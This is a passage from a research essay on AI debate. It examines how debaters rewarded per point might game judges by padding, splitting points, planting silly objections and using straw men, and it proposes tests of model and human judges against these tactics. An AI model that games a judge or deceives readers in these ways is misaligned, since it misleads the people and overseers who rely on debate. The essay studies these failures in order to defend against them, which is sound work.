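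Training on labelled examples raises the scores considerably. In *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) found that GPT-4 named the right fallacy in 40% of the Logic examples, while a much smaller model trained on the dataset reached 80%. They also report that having a model write a counterargument first worked well for simpler fallacies, including the straw man.

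But a high score may show only that a model recognises the kind of argument in which a fallacy occurs. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, point out that citing a climatologist on the climate and citing a talk-show host on it are the same kind of argument, but only the second is a fallacy. Standard tests contain almost no sound arguments of the kinds that fallacies imitate. Two annotators found 3 such arguments among 183 supposedly valid examples.

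The researchers therefore wrote sound counterparts to fallacious arguments, on the same topics and of similar length. A trained classifier that had wrongly flagged 16.6% of the valid examples in the original test as fallacious flagged 58.9% of the new ones. It usually recognised the type of argument without checking whether the writer had misused it. Three general language models not trained on these tests showed the same weakness.

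That study covered fallacies such as slippery slopes and false appeals to authority, so the figure may not hold for straw men. But if a judge wrongly rejected an honest point 58.9% of the time, under the rules that withdraw pay for rebutted points, it would earn 1.5 − 2.5 × 0.589 = 0.03 on average, and a debater would have almost no reason to raise it.

A judge may do better when told what to look for. Shen and colleagues used a model to check whether each argument they had generated contained the intended fallacy, and its verdicts matched those of five experts more than 95% of the time. The model knew which fallacy to expect, as a judge would after an opponent complains of a straw man. The judge must also be able to reject false complaints.

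Judges also differ greatly in how well they resist a straw man. On one of Shen and colleagues' question sets, Llama 3.1 8B avoided switching to the wrong answer in only 21.7% of cases after up to three rounds of straw man arguments, compared with 46.3% for Llama 3.1 405B and 86.5% for DeepSeek-V3. These numbers measure resistance to persuasion, not the ability to detect a straw man, since a model might spot one and still give in to it.

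### A distorted objection and a missing one

According to *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (2024), four fallacy datasets define the straw man as misrepresenting an opponent's argument. The definitions don't depend on whether the opponent had a better one. In an example from *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a shared test for detecting propaganda, Mike says that he doesn't believe in any gods, and Zebedee replies that Mike must think the universe created itself. A reader can see the distortion by comparing the two lines.

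If the original is outside the transcript, the judge needs a copy. In *Missci* (2024), a dataset of misrepresented scientific papers, the gap in the reasoning becomes clear only when the reader sees the relevant passage of the paper. A judge would likewise need the letter in the local newspaper to know whether A had reported it fairly.

A judge who has both texts can still miss a straw man. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites research by Yeomans, who found that people often fail to notice when an account of an argument is a straw man. It also cites evidence that a straw man is more effective when its wording stays close to the original. B said that the city would lose its *fare* income, so "B says the city would lose its income" may be more dangerous than "B says the city would go bankrupt".

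A judge can't spot a weak man just by comparing texts, because the judge has to know that a stronger objection exists. Zamaraeva and colleagues relied on similar knowledge when they defined a straw man as a position that no competent author would hold. Their annotators could apply that definition because they knew the field. A weak judge, though, may not know the strongest case against free buses.

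If an opponent B, rewarded by the point, raises the missing objection about crowding, the judge only has to compare it with the objection in the letter. This fails if B doesn't know the better objection either, which is quite likely when one model plays both sides.

A reader who has never thought about crowding won't notice that it is missing, even after reading the whole transcript, and may find a debate about the letter satisfying. The strongest remedy is a reference list written by people who know the subject, but it only works if they thought of the missing objection.

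### A test of judges

A designer could measure these abilities before training any debaters. Experts would write honest transcripts on questions they know well and state what the reader has to decide. They would then insert a fault into some copies and a sound counterpart of similar length into others, as Singh and colleagues did for fallacies.

| Planted fault | Sound counterpart | What a good judge does |
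|---|---|---|
| Fares pay for fuel, for drivers and for maintenance | More buses would need fuel, qualified drivers and depot space | Counts one consideration in the first and three in the second |
| "B claims that the city would lose its income" | "B claims that the city would lose its fare income" | Rejects only the first |
| A answers the letter in the local paper and leaves out crowding | A answers the letter and crowding | Notices what the first leaves out |
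| Free buses would ruin the shoe shops | The transport grant may depend on charging fares | Rejects the first and asks for evidence of the second |

Two experts should label every item independently. The designer should keep the items they disagree about in a separate set, because trained debaters are likely to exploit such cases. Judges should be able to answer "cannot tell", which is the right response to the grant until somebody has read its terms.

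The judges should range from a small model to the strongest available, and include people who do and don't know about buses. Each judge would first assess the points alone, then assess them again after an opponent had challenged both the planted faults and the sound counterparts. In a third condition, a fresh copy of the judge would choose between complete honest and gamed transcripts without assessing individual points. With 200 items of each kind, the margin of error on a detection rate near 60% would be about seven percentage points, or more if many items came from the same debate.

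If weak judges working alone separated the faults from the sound counterparts nearly as well as the experts, that would support rewarding debaters by the point. If the judges failed alone but succeeded once somebody pointed to the fault, without also accepting false challenges, the case for rewarding an opponent would be stronger. Suppose true challenges led a judge to reject 85% of the repeated fragments, and false ones led it to reject 20% of the separate points. Under the withdrawal rules, a fragment would score 1.5 − 2.5 × 0.85 = −0.625 on average and a separate point 1.5 − 2.5 × 0.2 = 1. Debaters would stop splitting points but still have a reason to raise real considerations.

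If judges still misjudged single points even with an opponent's help, but reliably chose the honest transcript, the designer should trust the whole-transcript verdict more than the count. If only the strongest judges succeeded, whatever the condition, none of the three approaches would be safe with a weaker judge.

A judge that passes the test could still fail during training. Suppose it misses 10% of fragments, depending on their wording. A debater that tries 16 wordings has an 81% chance of getting at least one past the judge, and training then makes that wording more common. The designer should run the test again with items written by a model that has had many attempts at fooling the judge.

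## Does a weak point that has been rebutted mislead the reader?

When A plants the objection about handling money and answers it, the councillor has two more sentences to read. If that is the only harm, a length limit may be enough. But the exchange may also leave the councillor keener on free buses than the facts justify. In that case, a length limit would reduce the number of such exchanges without making each one less misleading, and the reward would train debaters to distort the judgement the debate is meant to inform.

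A debater can persuade a reader without misleading them. If A raises the lost fare income and shows that savings on ticketing would cover part of it, the councillor has a reason to view free buses more favourably. If A improves the councillor's view just as much by refuting the claim that passengers would forget how to handle money, it has misled the councillor, because that claim was never a reason to oppose free buses.

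### Why it might do no harm

A planted objection has to be easy to refute, so a councillor will often see that it is silly and skip to the next point. Some poor objections, like the one in the letter to the local paper, do deserve a reply. When the debaters trade weak points, each gives the other an easy win, so any effects on the reader may cancel out.

This defence works better for planted objections than for split points. B's sentences about fuel, wages and maintenance are all true, and none looks silly enough to skip. The defence also depends on readers drawing no further conclusion from an objection they dismiss.

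### What a row of easy victories suggests

A reader could draw a wrong conclusion even while recognising that every planted objection is silly. Suppose the councillor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a serious objection to free buses exists, and assumes that a thorough debate would mention it 80% of the time. The transcript contains five silly objections, all refuted, and no serious one. By Bayes' rule, the councillor should now put the chance of a serious objection at

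(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 17%.

But debaters who earn points for easy rebuttals may mention a serious objection only 30% of the time. The correct figure would then be 0.35/0.85, or 41%. The councillor reasoned correctly from a false belief about how the debaters chose their objections. The five refuted objections made the search look thorough, when a transcript with none would have looked incomplete.

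If the harm arises this way, a note telling readers what the debaters earn points for might prevent much of it. Experiments are needed to find out whether real readers think this way.

### Raising an objection and refuting it

Persuasion researchers have long compared one-sided messages, which ignore opposing arguments, with two-sided messages, which discuss them. Some two-sided messages refute those arguments, and others only mention them. Daniel O'Keefe's *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises his 1999 meta-analysis of these experiments.

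| Comparison with ignoring the objection | Studies | Average effect on persuasion (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning and refuting it | 42 | +0.08 |
| Mentioning it without refuting it | 65 | −0.05 |

Earlier research had ranked the three kinds of message in the same order. A correlation of 0.08 is small. If half of all readers agree with the message, about 54% of those who read the refutation agree, compared with 46% of those who read nothing about the objection.

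Results also vary widely around the average. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 107 studies of one-sided and two-sided messages and found an average correlation of −0.002. Their total matches the 42 and 65 studies added together, so the two opposite effects probably cancelled out. They also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the result of a similar new study should fall 95% of the time. It ran from −0.277 to 0.273, so a two-sided message could do noticeably better or worse than a one-sided one. Across all the kinds of message they reviewed, 90 of the 93 intervals for a single specified condition included both positive and negative values, so specifying the circumstances rarely settled the direction of the effect.

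For planted objections, the more serious limitation is that these averages combine silly objections with serious ones. The gain of 0.08 could come entirely from good replies to objections that already worried the reader, which would be persuasion without deception. The results show only that A can gain with the reader, as well as with the judge, by raising an objection and answering it. They also suggest that A's case would suffer slightly if A left its planted objections unanswered, which A has more reason to do if rebutted points no longer earn pay.

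### What onlookers make of a straw man

Experiments on straw men are closer to this case, because the target is weak by design. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, showed people short exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B then restated them accurately, distorted them or didn't restate them at all, and in every version gave the same argument for the other charity. Three experiments, with 200 participants each, measured trust in B, how reasonable B seemed, and persuasion.

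Distortion lowered trust by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale compared with an accurate restatement, and by 0.35 compared with no restatement. It lowered ratings of reasonableness by 0.74 and 0.67, respectively. But it had no significant effect on which charity people preferred or how far they agreed with B. Younis suggests that readers judged B's conduct separately from B's argument for the charity, which was the same in every condition.

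This supports the harmless view, since B gained nothing from the distortion and lost some trust. Earlier results are less reassuring. In 2009 experiments that Younis reviews, Bizer and colleagues asked people to choose between two fictional candidates for public office, one of whom sometimes used a straw man. The straw man made no difference across the whole sample, but it helped the candidate among people who believed the election was in a distant state and so had little reason to read closely. It also worked better on people who like to form an opinion quickly.

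Wording also affects whether readers accept a straw man. In French-language experiments, Jennifer Schumann, Oswald and colleagues found that readers accepted one more readily when it distorted the other speaker's argument than when it distorted the position the argument supported. A debater trained against readers could discover such differences without being told about them.

Most planted objections may not cause the same loss of trust. Readers of the charity exchanges could see A's actual words, and people in a separate test rated the distorted versions as clearly inaccurate. An objection that begins "one objection is" doesn't misquote anyone, so readers have no misquotation to hold against the debater.

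### Resistance to later objections

A refuted objection may also affect how the reader responds to the next one. The psychologist William McGuire began studying this effect, which he called inoculation, in the early 1960s. Readers who see weakened attacks on a belief, together with refutations, tend to keep the belief when they later meet a stronger attack. The protection can extend to attacks that the refutations didn't cover.

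In the free-bus debate, reading a reply to the letter in the local paper should make the councillor harder to sway with the same poor argument at the public meeting. But if the resistance spreads, reading five refuted silly objections might also make the councillor too quick to dismiss the good objection about crowding, which the transcript left out. That harm would appear only after the debate, when somebody raises crowding, so a test that asked for the councillor's opinion immediately after reading would miss it.

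The comparison has an important limit. McGuire's early experiments used beliefs that almost everyone already held, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. A councillor who hasn't decided on free buses has no settled belief to protect.

### Counting arguments instead of weighing them

Even without rebuttals, padding could mislead readers who take a long list of points as a sign of a strong case. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people may learn the rule that length implies strength if the strong messages they have seen were usually longer and more detailed. They cite a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which readers who seemed to rely on such rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three.

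Readers who care about the outcome appear to behave differently. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied the quality of a message's arguments, the expertise of its source and its relevance to the reader. When the issue affected readers personally, the quality of the arguments influenced their attitudes most; otherwise, the source's expertise did. O'Keefe's review reports that many later studies also found careful readers more sensitive to argument quality.

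Even so, the evidence is uncertain. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* reports that earlier tests of whether personal stakes make readers less biased gave "somewhat unstable results", and its own experiments gave the idea only some support. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting that Petty and Cacioppo's "weak" arguments differed from their "strong" ones both in strength and in how favourable their content was. A reader who rejected the weak arguments might therefore have disliked what the arguments described without noticing any fault in the reasoning.

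The amount of evidence in a message has one of the more dependable effects on persuasion in the research. O'Keefe and Hoeken report an average correlation of 0.225 across 31 studies, with a prediction interval from 0.040 to 0.395. Of the 30 choices about messages that they reviewed, this was one of only two whose interval excluded zero. The average for strong over weak arguments was slightly lower, at 0.190, and its interval included zero. Readers are often right to be persuaded by more evidence, but the effect also means that a debater gains from appearing to have more. One point about the lost fares, split into three, can look like three pieces of evidence.

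A councillor has good reason to read closely, but also has other papers to read before the meeting. Padding could wear down the attention the councillor needs to guard against it. Extra length may already have helped to sway readers of the detective-story debates that Liu and colleagues tested.

### Why the parts can seem more likely than the whole

Splitting a point may also change how likely a reader thinks it is. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people judge the probability of descriptions, not of the events behind them, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, *s*, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of one possibility, *X*, over its alternative, *Y*, is

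*s*(*X*) / (*s*(*X*) + *s*(*Y*)).

Unpacking a possibility means listing the ways it could come about, which tends to increase its support. Suppose the councillor has to judge whether free buses would force the city to cut services. The possibility that it cuts services has a support of 2, and the possibility that it doesn't has a support of 3, so the judged probability of cuts is 2/5, or 40%. B then describes cuts caused by a lack of money for fuel, drivers or maintenance. If this raises the support for cuts to 3, their judged probability rises to 50%, although B has given no new evidence about the budget.

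Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If A instead lists a parking charge, savings on tickets and a larger grant as ways to avoid cuts, support for no cuts might rise from 3 to 4.5, and the probability of cuts would fall to 2/6.5, or 31%. Tversky and Koehler found both effects in their experiments.

Researchers have since found the effect in many other settings. Karmarkar (2022) lists studies in which unpacking changed how likely people thought it was that a patient would survive, a product would fail, or a financial audit or trial would end a certain way. One explanation is that each extra cause makes the outcome more prominent in the reader's mind.

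The details of the theory have held up less well. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, the probabilities people give them should add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below that, and proposed an extension to account for them. Their results cast doubt on the formula more than on the effect of unpacking.

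An increase after unpacking isn't always a mistake either. A councillor who had never thought about the drivers' wages may have underestimated the risk of cuts, and B's list may correct that. The same list would mislead a councillor who had already considered the whole budget.

### Why the parts can seem to matter more

A reader also has to decide how much each consideration matters. Decision analysts often help with this by drawing a value tree, a diagram that divides a goal into objectives and the objectives into more specific attributes. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to assign weights in trees that had the same three objectives but between three and six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree with more detail. This splitting bias appeared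 with several ways of eliciting the weights, though it was somewhat smaller when the weights were derived from overall judgements.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers a simple model of the cause, in which people start by giving equal weight to everything at the same level of the tree, then adjust too little towards what they really think.

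Suppose the councillor considers access, car traffic and lost fares equally important, so each should get a third of the weight. If B splits lost fares into fuel, wages and maintenance, the councillor sees five items and starts with 20% for each, which gives lost fares 60%. If the councillor then adjusts halfway back towards a third, lost fares still get 47%. In this model, listing the three fragments under a single heading would fix the problem, because the councillor would start with a third for each heading.

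Group averages may exaggerate how widespread the bias is. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, reanalysed data from earlier experiments and argued that we can infer little about any one person from an average across many. Averages also tend towards equal weights, which can look like a bias when there is none. An average weight of 47% for lost fares could mean that most councillors were slightly biased, or that a few had changed their minds completely.

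Support theory and the splitting bias both suggest that B's fragments could gain extra weight with the reader, as well as waste space. But no opponent replied in these experiments. In a debate, A could reply that one parking charge would replace all the lost fares, and that might restore the original weight. Rebutting each fragment separately might instead reinforce the extra weight, by confirming that there were three things to discuss.

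### When the reader is a model

A language model acting as a judge or an auditor may read the transcript before any person does. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) asked five models 30 controversial historical, political and religious questions, with and without a list of arguments for one side. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the majority response counted as its answer.

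When the arguments appeared as a single paragraph before a direct yes-or-no question, the share of questions on which the open model gpt-oss-120b agreed with their side rose from 13% to 60%. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 10% to 43%. Replacing the arguments with ones from another question consistently weakened the effect, so the models were responding mainly to the arguments' content.

Each question had between three and seven arguments, and the number showed no consistent relationship with how convincing they were. This is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about padding, but each question had its own list, so the subject varied along with the number of arguments. A proper test would give a model different numbers of arguments on the same question. These arguments were also relevant and accurate, unlike the argument about the ruin of the shoe shops.

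Older results suggest that models can be more easily persuaded by bad arguments than by good ones. In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023) had one model try to persuade another of 200 claims on controversial topics. When a helper model rewrote the persuader's arguments to include fallacies, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were persuaded 41% and 69% more often, respectively, than when the persuader reasoned properly. The helper could choose from a list of fallacies that included straw men, false information and personal attacks, so the figures don't isolate the effect of straw men. Both models are also long out of date.

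Both studies show that the arguments a judge model reads can change its view. But the model didn't read a weak argument together with its rebuttal in either study, so they don't show whether a weak argument still affects the judge after someone rebuts it.

### From essays to debate transcripts

Nobody appears to have tested whether planting and refuting objections in an AI debate shifts readers' beliefs. In most of the human studies, people read a message by one author, who could choose both the objection and the reply. A debate has a second speaker, who might point out that the objection was silly. Younis lists the effect of refutation in dialogues as a question for future research, and the charity exchanges ended before A could answer.

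A direct experiment would give each reader one of four versions of the free-bus transcript: the original, one with a silly objection and its reply, one with a serious objection and its reply, and one with neutral text of the same length. The deletion audit already compares versions with and without a point. Adding the neutral text would show whether the silly objection has any effect beyond making the transcript longer, and adding the serious objection would show how far good arguments shift readers.

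If the silly objection changed as many votes as the average refutation in O'Keefe's meta-analysis, the difference would be about eight percentage points. A test would need roughly 610 readers per version to detect that difference 80% of the time. Including several silly objections in one transcript might have a larger effect, which would take fewer readers to detect, and would also be closer to what a trained debater would write.

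Besides recording votes, the experimenters should ask readers how likely they think it is that a serious objection exists, because the Bayesian example predicts that this estimate will fall even among readers who laughed at the silly objections. A week later, they could show everyone the argument about crowding. If readers of the silly objections were the least willing to take it seriously, the planted exchanges would have done harm beyond taking up space.
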